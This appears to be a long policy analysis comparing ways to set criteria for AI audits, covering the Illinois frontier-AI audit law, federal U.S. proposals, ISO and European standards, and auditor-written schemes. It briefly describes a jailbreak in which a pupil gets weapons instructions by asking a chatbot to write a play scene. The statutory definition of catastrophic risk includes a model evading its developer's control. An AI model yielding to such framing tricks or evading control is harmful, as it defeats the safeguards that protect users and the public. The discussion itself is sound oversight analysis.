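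Under this plan, audits would cover the system, the company's governance and particular uses. A model that designed dental implants would face stricter requirements than one that designed car parts. The board might also accredit auditors, or it might only publish standards.

This is only partly an argument for regulators, because Manheim and colleagues consider government agencies too slow to keep changing detailed requirements. They prefer an independent board whose standards regulators could later adopt, but they are inconsistent about how much power it should have. In one passage they say that audits establish the facts and lawmakers decide what to require, while in another they say that standard-setters define tests a model must pass before its development or release can continue. A board that set such tests would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, and it would need legal authority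 to stop a company that disagreed.

Manheim and colleagues draw their evidence from other industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting, but the accounting parallel is looser than they suggest. FASB writes the rules for company accounts, which are the criteria in a financial audit, while other bodies write the conduct rules for auditors. An AI board would have to do both jobs or leave one to another body. Manheim and colleagues also leave the board's funding and membership to a future coalition that would include the AI companies, so it is hard to judge how independent the board would be.

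### How a law can supply criteria

A legislature that wants audits has at least four ways to supply the criteria. The table applies them to the school chatbot.

| Method | What it could mean for the chatbot | Who can change the criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the measure into the law | The statute requires refusal of 99 per cent of weapons requests | The legislature | A poor measure may stay in force for years |
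| Delegate it to an agency | The statute requires adequate protection, and an agency sets the figure | The agency, usually after public consultation | The agency needs experts, and a new government may change its course |
| Refer to an outside standard | The statute requires testing under a published technical standard | The body that wrote the standard | A suitable standard may not exist |
| Enforce the company's own promises | The company announces a target of 95 per cent and must meet it | The company | The company can promise very little |

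New York City's hiring law uses the second method. The statute requires testing for disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the calculation in its rules. The department chose overall selection or scoring rates, which don't account for whether applicants are qualified.

A legislature that delegates the choice of criteria to a regulator keeps that choice with a public body and makes it easier to revise. It can also delegate the rules for auditors' conduct. Two California bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have the state's Attorney General set professional standards for auditors of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Such standards can cover how auditors stay independent and what evidence they collect, but somebody still has to define what a safe companion chatbot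 does when a teenager confides in it.

By referring to outside standards in a law, lawmakers can draw on expertise they don't have. But they also give part of a public decision to a body that voters can't remove, and if the reference is vague, nobody may know which standard applies.

Holding a company to its own promises requires the least expertise from the state and lets the criteria change as fast as the technology. But it loses most of the advantages of public standards, because the company decides how much risk is acceptable and two companies can face different criteria under the same law.

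### What Illinois requires

Illinois mostly combines the last two methods. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to also require a yearly independent audit. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

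The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a "large frontier developer" if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

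The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An Illinois auditor would therefore have no reason to examine the hiring tool or the school chatbot's advice to a distressed pupil.

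Some of the audit criteria come directly from the statute. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit covers it only to the extent that the company's framework does.

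The more demanding criteria come from the framework, which the developer writes. Legislators listed ten topics it must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and internal governance, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It must then comply with what it has written.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release. The statute requires the company to address outside testing, but the company chose the two weeks itself. If the biologists get only two days, the auditor should report a deviation. If the company had promised two days, the same test would comply. The company can later shorten the testing period, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public can object, but the Act gives no official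 the power to refuse the change.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company that qualifies, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty still makes ambitious promises riskier than vague ones. Publishing the frameworks encourages stronger commitments, because journalists and customers can compare them across companies, and a company with an obviously weak framework may damage its reputation. It is too early to know which pressure will be stronger.

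### What the Illinois auditor reports

The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where needed. The report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the methods and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

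The law firm Cooley tells clients that AI audits involve judgements about model safety and proof that safeguards work. The Illinois report could contain less. An auditor has to check that the company reviewed its safeguards as its framework promised, but the Act does not require the auditor to say whether those safeguards are good enough.

The developer then has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report online, and to send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, and where possible it must describe what it has removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so the state may not see the full findings even though it requires the developer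 to open its records to the auditor.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also needs experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't define the phrase or tell any agency to write such standards.

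In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for rules on auditing financial statements. Courts often give technical terms their technical meaning, which is the best argument that Illinois meant to import the accountants' rules.

The rest of the provision doesn't fit this reading well. The subject matter is a company's safety work, which accountants would usually examine under their rules for other kinds of assurance. The Act also calls for expertise in frontier models and doesn't mention an accounting licence. On another reading, the phrase refers to whatever standards AI auditors generally accept. But Brown found that these auditors hadn't even agreed on how large a sample to use, so there may be few such standards yet.

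The most workable interpretation is probably that auditors take general rules on planning, scepticism, evidence and documentation from accountancy, and add methods for AI as the field agrees on them. The Act's wording permits this but doesn't require it.

The Act doesn't specify whether an audit must give reasonable or limited assurance, or how large a deviation must be to count as material. Both affect how much readers can rely on the report. A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, so an auditor who borrowed those rules would have to do far more work than one who offered only a light review. Yet both auditors' published reports might say that the company had "substantially complied".

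The accountants' rules could also conflict with the Act's security provisions. ISAE 3000 requires detailed records, but Illinois lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying, and stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials. Some restriction is sensible when the evidence might help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But an auditor who can't take notes away will struggle to show a regulator how the audit reached its conclusion.

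A court might eventually decide what the phrase means. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to get an audit "as required", and could perhaps argue that a superficial audit doesn't count. Until somebody brings such a case, the firms that take on the first audits in 2028 will largely decide for themselves what the phrase means, and a law meant to put audits under public rules will have left the conduct rules to the auditors.

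### Licensed verifiers in the federal proposals

In June 2026 two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would give regulators a much larger role than in Illinois. A Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce would license the auditors, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, along with minimum requirements for the audits.

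A large developer would need an audit every six months. The IVO would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. In the biologists' example, it could report that two days of testing was too short even if the company had promised only two days.

The draft legally defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is a public rule on acceptable risk, but it is far from a criterion an auditor can apply. Two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

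The draft leaves the detailed criteria to the IVOs, subject to government approval. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposed to use, and the center's director could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Two IVOs might get approval for different tests, and a developer could then choose between them. The director's minimum requirements might limit how much the tests differed, depending on how specific those requirements were.

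In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as drawn from the larger draft. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill with two House committees and no further action.

The FRONTIER Act would set audit requirements by company size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would need a yearly audit against its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

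The bill would correct one weakness of the Illinois approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If one of those requirements were two weeks of outside testing, no company could satisfy its auditor by promising two days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model in an emergency.

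The bill doesn't solve the puzzle about auditing standards. It asks for compliance audits that follow "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", with "approaches" in place of the "standards" in the accountants' technical term. The change may have nothing to do with accountancy, because the drafters made the same substitution in passages about risk management and the format of reports. This wording would give an auditor more freedom and a court even less to hold the auditor to.

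### Whether governments have the expertise

The most practical objection is that governments lack people who understand frontier AI. Manheim and colleagues themselves raise a version of it, noting that regulators in fields such as medicine know how to judge human professionals but are sometimes poorly equipped to judge AI systems.

To help the center hire experts, the Great American AI Act draft authorises $100 million a year for three years, lets the center charge fees to IVOs and large developers, and allows salaries up to that of the vice-president. It also provides for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on licences. AI companies can still pay their best researchers far more, but a regulator that approves other people's tests needs fewer specialists than one that designs and runs its own.

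Illinois avoids most of the problem by giving its agency a small role. The agency collects reports and recommends changes to the law, but it doesn't write audit standards or license auditors. This costs little, but it leaves no public official responsible for checking whether auditors use sound methods.

### Whether they can revise the rules in time

Legislatures are slow, and agencies usually have to consult the public before they change a rule. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of framework requirements would be quick for a government, but Anthropic has been revising its own safety policy much more often. A detailed federal rule could easily be out of date, written for last year's models.

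Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks licensing deals with this. He praises the FRONTIER Act for using licensed verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Each verifier would have to explain how it would keep its methods up to date, and would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. Verifiers could presumably adopt a new test faster than Congress could pass a law.

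The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up part of the original case, because the faster verifiers can change their tests, the more of the public choice they make. A regulator can limit this by fixing the outcome, such as the maximum acceptable chance of a catastrophe, and letting the tests vary. The federal texts set an outcome, but "benefits outweigh risks" is so broad that the verifier and whoever approved its plan would still make much of the decision.

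Manheim and colleagues offer another way to speed up regulation. They point out that the US workplace safety regulator issues letters explaining how existing requirements apply to new cases. An AI regulator could do the same when a developer adds a feature that the rules don't explicitly address. Such letters can clarify an ambiguous rule, but they can't fix one that measures the wrong thing.

### Whether companies or politicians will capture them

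Public standard-setters can end up serving the industry they oversee. Manheim and colleagues cite research on this danger in medicines regulation, and on weak auditing in mining and chocolate production. They expect AI companies to try to shape the standards, and they concede that a board wouldn't solve the problem by itself. They hope that open proceedings with many participants would make industry influence easier to see. But open proceedings help those who can afford to attend, and AI companies can send more people than a group of rejected job applicants can.

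The federal proposals would require IVOs to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would also report every year on whether IVOs remained independent. These safeguards apply mainly to the auditors, so an Under Secretary who was close to the industry could still set weak minimum requirements, which even independent auditors would then apply.

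Elections can also undo public standards. In a 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance for evaluating and auditing AI, and the next administration revoked the order. A statute is harder to reverse, but the audit provisions in the June draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because the first audit would be due a year after enactment, developers might go through only four or five rounds. An expiry date forces Congress to review rules that may be outdated, but also lets opponents end the audits by blocking renewal.

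Regulatory capture would do more harm under uniform federal rules. Without them, states can experiment, and a strict state can make up for a lax one. The June draft would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on auditing and reporting catastrophic risks. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passes the bill soon enough, federal rules could displace the Illinois audits before the first one begins.

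## The case for standards set by standards bodies and the accounting profession

Some people think AI audits should build on existing standards bodies, such as ISO, and on the accounting profession, which has long experience of checking other people's claims. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Committees of experts from many countries wrote it, and companies adopt it by choice, so an act of Congress couldn't cancel it as it could the Illinois audits.

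### Seven commissioners or thousands of experts

California's SB 813 would have had a seven-member state commission write audit standards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In an objection reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber argued that "no seven individuals" could know enough to judge standards for all the specialised fields in which companies use AI, such as health care, finance, transport and education. Established standards bodies, by contrast, bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees over many years.

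The Chamber is right that writing good criteria takes a wide range of knowledge. For the school chatbot, a committee would need a chemist who knows which details of a weapon are dangerous, someone who understands how teenagers talk, and a statistician. The hiring tool would need a different committee. But the members of a commission don't have to write all the criteria themselves. SB 813 told the commission to convene working groups and to evaluate existing standards first, and the committee's staff suggested letting working groups draft standards for the commission to adopt. At ISO, for example, a welding committee writes the welding standards, so the governing council doesn't need to be expert in welding.

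The better argument for standards bodies is that they already have committees, a procedure and an international network. At ISO, national members comment on a draft and then vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the members taking part in the work approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. This procedure makes it hard for one company or country to push through a rule that suits only itself, though a consensus can still be wrong.

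An international standard also spares companies from having to meet a different one in each state. TechNet, a trade association that opposed California's SB 813, complained that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar but distinct schemes, and that a developer could face conflicting "best practices". A company can show the same ISO certificate to customers in all three states.

The certificate is also subject to a system of oversight. A certification body audits the company, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. National accreditation bodies recognise one another's work under international agreements, so a buyer in Chicago can place some trust in a certificate issued in Munich. A new AI commission would have to build a similar system or use the existing one.

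### How an auditor checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements, covering the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The company behind the school chatbot would start by defining the scope of its management system, meaning the products and parts of the business it covers. A narrow scope can leave out the product a buyer cares about.

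Next the company assesses its risks. It lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and decides which ones to deal with. It must also assess how its systems affect individuals and society. For the chatbot, the company should record both the weapons requests and the bad advice to distressed pupils at this stage.

The company then picks controls, the measures it uses to manage those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, covering areas such as responsibilities, data quality, testing, records of how a system behaves, and ways for users to report problems. The company must check its choices against this list for omissions, but it can leave out controls and add others. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which names the controls that apply and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The standard doesn't require the company to publish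 this statement, but a reader can't tell what a certificate covers without it.

The certification audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the documents. If the company's procedure requires a safety test before every release, the auditor might pick four releases and ask for the test records. A missing record is a "nonconformity". The company has to correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate, while a minor one usually needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

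ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which requires certification bodies to manage conflicts of interest and bars them from selling advice on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, chiefly on what the audit team must know and how much time the audit should take. Together with ISO/IEC 42001, which supplies the criteria, it answers much of the complaint that AI audits "have no standards", at least for audits of how a company manages AI.

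### What the certificate leaves out

Suppose the chatbot company's procedure requires staff to test each new version with 500 weapons requests, and allows release if the chatbot refuses at least 95 per cent of them. The latest version refuses 480, or 96 per cent. Staff file the results, a manager signs the release, and the auditor finds everything in order, so the company deserves its certificate. But the chatbot still gave harmful answers to 20 of the 500 requests, and a school district that wanted a 99 per cent refusal rate has bought a product that doesn't meet its requirement.

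The district learns from the certificate that somebody at the company is responsible for the risk, that the company tests before it releases, and that it has a process for dealing with failures. A company without these practices is probably more likely to release a dangerous chatbot by accident. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own threshold, and the auditor doesn't need to send the chatbot a single request.

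*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine *Compact*, acknowledges that neither ISO standard covers the assurance of individual AI systems or is enough for the European Union's AI Act. It recommends combining checks on the company's processes with tests of the system's behaviour.

The article's example is a fictional lender whose model scores loan applicants. The lender tells rejected applicants what would have changed the result, such as another €500 of monthly income. An auditor of processes could confirm that the lender has a procedure for these explanations and that managers review it. An auditor of behaviour could resubmit a rejected application with the extra €500 and see whether the model approves it. If the model still rejects it, the lender is giving applicants false explanations even though its procedure is well run.

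The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is another widely used source of criteria with a similar gap. It is free and voluntary, and organises a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can take criteria from it, such as a requirement that the company evaluate bias and document the result. But the framework has no certificate and no pass marks. The employer with the hiring tool could satisfy the bias criterion by documenting only the more flattering of its ratios.

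### What accountants bring

Accountants would mainly contribute a way to hold the auditor responsible. A firm that uses ISAE 3000 must follow the profession's code of ethics and run a system for controlling the quality of its work. For some engagements, a second senior person reviews the main judgements before the report goes out. Professional bodies or regulators inspect firms' files afterwards. An accountant who signs a careless report can lose a licence, which professional testers of AI models usually don't have. The client, or in some places others who relied on the report, can also sue.

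Four trade associations, including the Chamber and TechNet, asked for this kind of accountability when they wrote about another California bill. They wanted certified professionals who face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and must keep clients' secrets. They didn't name accountants, but no other occupation fits the description as well. Such a requirement would also exclude many of the people who currently know how to test a model.

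Amendments to SB 813 agreed in July 2026 would also have given the accounting profession more influence. An earlier version of the bill reserved a seat on the commission for the president of the state's Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, or the president's designee. The amendments would have given that seat to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession", and told the commission to align its work with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable.

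The main skill accountants lack is testing models. Compact reports that the lack of a clear standard makes some auditors hesitant to take on AI work and encourages them to rely on creativity, general IT audit experience and professional judgement. Creativity helps an auditor think up ways to break a chatbot, but it is a less reassuring basis for deciding when to stop testing, because the profession has no shared idea yet of how much testing is enough. Even if the firm hires outside experts, a partner who has never tried to break a language model must judge the quality of their testing.

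Accountants also need somebody to supply the criteria. Compact describes criteria for AI audits as "dynamic and adaptable" to each system, and says this could make audits inconsistent. To limit the inconsistency, it suggests using recognised frameworks, such as the two ISO standards and the NIST framework, and disclosing how the auditor chose the criteria. None of the three sets a pass mark for a loan model. The profession's strongest claim is therefore to write the conduct rules, because it depends on standards bodies or lawmakers for the criteria as much as any other auditor does.

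### The European route

The European Union gives standards bodies a formal role in its law. In the AI Act, lawmakers set general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and left most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reported that the committee had more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. National bodies and other interested parties then comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.

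The Commission reviews the finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, companies that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

Officials review the standards while they are being drafted. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission reported that seven of its staff were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can explain the law but don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of technical detail. The Commission's checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests.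 These requirements are close to what ISAE 3000 means by reliable criteria, and go well beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a chatbot.

The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, but concluded that the standard's purpose and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a threat to the company's own goals, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard for quality management systems. This weakens the argument based on international reach, since a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may need to repeat much of the work for Europe.

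### Which European standards exist

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the European standard, EN 18286, as the first in support of the AI Act, covering governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it.

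It was still the only one that month, according to an update of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Two of the missing standards had gone out as drafts for comment in May: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
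| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; draft out for comment in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development; draft out for comment in May |
| General-purpose AI models | None | No request from the Commission as of October |

JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published ones include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but only EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity with the Act.

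If the developer of the employer's hiring tool follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that the developer has an adequate quality management system, but not that the tool is accurate or its training data free of bias, which are separate requirements. So Europe's first harmonised standard for AI, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets criteria for the company rather than the tool. The Act also lets the developer of a hiring tool assess its own compliance, so even a complete set of standards wouldn't guarantee an independent audit.

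The Commission points developers of the large models behind chatbots to a code of practice. The Parliament's briefing stresses that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity.

### Slow drafting

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and renewed the request in June 2025. The Parliament's briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, while JTC 21's slides for the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards have missed both dates.

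In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, blaming late standards, among other things, for making them too costly to apply on time. The rules for systems such as hiring tools will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The delay gives companies more time to bring systems to market under the old rules, because a tool already on sale before its date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

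Supporters of standards bodies can reply that legislatures are no faster. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication, and the first harmonised standard took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request. But the standard arrived more than two years after the Act's publication, even though the Commission made that request before lawmakers had adopted the Act.

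CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, exceptionally, a draft can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the public enquiry. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A consumer group that spots a bad measure could see it published anyway and have to wait for the revision. This saves time by cutting back the consensus procedure, which is one of the best reasons for using a standards body.

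A more promising answer is to put requirements that change slowly into formal standards and the tests into documents that can be revised faster. A duty to keep logs will probably still make sense in five years, but a list of weapons requests may be out of date within five months. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although it had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman.

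### Company-heavy committees

Corporate Europe Observatory accused technology companies in *Bias baked in* (2025) of writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. The campaign group identified 143 members of JTC 21, and Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reported the group's estimate that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16 per cent and civil society at 9 per cent.

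The Commission cites a survey with nearly the opposite result. A JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025 and found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Neither figure is very reliable. The campaigners identified fewer than half of the 300 or so experts that the ITU counted, and the questionnaire's results depend on who replied. A self-employed consultant might also be classed as a consultancy in one count and as an independent in the other.

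Outsiders can't settle the question because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the organisations' code of conduct restricts members from revealing who other participants work for. A reader of an audit report can at least find out who paid the auditor. The lack of disclosure is a serious weakness in a body whose work acquires legal force.

The Commission defends industry's central role, arguing that drafting takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also funds groups that represent other interests, with average annual grants for standards work of all kinds that include €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an association of small businesses leads the one on risk management and quality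 management. The weaker interests are therefore represented, though a few grant-funded experts will struggle to follow 35 documents.

KAN (2025), a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, supports stronger voting rights for such groups and more openness about who takes part. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards. But she urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would be an easy first step.

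### Documents behind paywalls

Standards bodies earn money by selling documents. A web shop sells EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), as a PDF, and ISO charges for ISO/IEC 42001. A large developer can easily afford the price, but it might matter to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the developer had to do, or to a small charity comparing several standards.

This objection is now somewhat weaker in Europe. In a 2024 case brought by Public.Resource.Org, a group that publishes legal documents, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once it has cited them, and these now include EN 18286. It refuses to disclose drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. People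 therefore can't easily find out how the committee arrived at a rule, even though they can read the rule after it takes effect.

The ruling doesn't help readers of ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't part of EU law. Governments could pay standards bodies to publish the standards that audits rely on. If they don't, auditors can quote the criteria in their audit reports, as far as copyright allows.

### Value choices in technical committees

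Funding free copies of standards and disclosing who employs committee members wouldn't settle who should make the choices in those standards. A committee that defines bias in hiring still has to decide whether to count all applicants or only the qualified ones, and that is as much a public choice as setting the chatbot's pass mark. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

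One answer is to divide the work between experts and lawmakers. A committee could define how to sample applicants, handle missing data and calculate each ratio, while lawmakers chose the ratio and the minimum. For the school chatbot, experts would decide what counts as a refusal, and elected officials would decide how many failures to tolerate. But lawmakers would have to be much more specific than they usually are. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves JTC 21 to decide what is appropriate or to pass the question on to each company.

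The EU has checks on what a committee decides. The Commission can decline to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one after citation. But the Commission concedes that it cannot interfere with the technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. An official who thought JTC 21 had picked the wrong measure of bias would have to show that the choice conflicted with the Act, which would be hard because the Act's term "appropriate" is so broad.

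## The case for standards written by the auditors

When a law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and no committee has defined one, the auditor who signs the report has to decide what that means. Supporters of auditor-written criteria think this is often better than waiting for a committee, because auditors test systems for a living and can change a test as soon as it stops working. In June 2026, California legislators were considering a state commission to write audit standards, but the law they passed at the end of August invites auditors to propose their own measures.

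### Three forms of auditor-written criteria

An auditor can write criteria for a single client, publish a scheme for many clients, or submit its methods to a public body for approval. The table applies each approach to the school chatbot.

| Form | What happens | Who can read the criteria | Who can reject weak criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for one client | The auditor and the company agree on the weapons requests and a pass mark before testing | The company and whoever receives the report | The company, or a school district that reads the report closely |
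| Published scheme | The auditor applies the same written requirements to every chatbot | Anyone | The scheme's owner, or buyers who stop accepting its certificate |
| Publicly approved methods | The auditor sends its test plan to an agency before offering audits | Depends on the law | The agency |

Criteria written for one client fit the product best, and ISAE 3000 allows them if the auditor finds them suitable. But the company helps write them, and other chatbots may never face the same test. A published scheme fits each product less closely but lets buyers compare them. Approval by a public body adds a reviewer who doesn't earn money from the audit, although that reviewer may know less about testing than the auditor.

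### What auditors know that committees don't

Suppose a pupil gets weapons instructions out of the chatbot by asking it to write a scene for a play. An auditor who finds this trick at one company can try it on the next client's chatbot the same week. A legislator would probably hear about it only after something had gone wrong.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about the most capable models. Auditors who work with several developers can spot patterns that no single developer sees, and can use what they learn from the most advanced systems to test weaker models that later present the same risks. They also note that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, though, so their record supports letting testers write tests more than it supports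 leaving the job to private firms.

Auditors can also act quickly because they don't need anyone's vote. The first harmonised European standard for AI took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request. An audit firm can rewrite a test in a few weeks, and it has a commercial reason to do so if customers notice that the old one misses obvious failures.

Competition between schemes could show which tests work. Suppose one in ten chatbots certified under one scheme has a serious incident within a year, compared with one in 20 under another. Buyers should prefer the second certificate, and insurers should charge its holders less. But a study would need about 430 chatbots under each scheme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and their owners would all have to report incidents honestly. Careful companies might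 also choose the stricter scheme, which would improve its record even if its tests prevented no incidents.

Competition can therefore improve tests for common failures, such as giving customers wrong information, but it can do little for tests meant to prevent an engineered epidemic, because comparing the schemes by their results would mean waiting for enough epidemics to happen.

### Freedom to choose the measure

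Brundage and colleagues combine freedom for auditors with substantial outside control. Brundage's co-authors include two people from the AI Underwriting Company, which sells certification, and one from Fathom, which sponsored California's bill. Both organisations would gain if private auditors had a larger role, though the paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

Supporters of auditor-written standards want auditors to judge companies against standards set in advance, with protection against companies gaming the criteria. But they regard standards for how companies work with outside assessors as immature, and they want auditors free to define their own metrics and criteria. Otherwise, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company passed tests the company chose.

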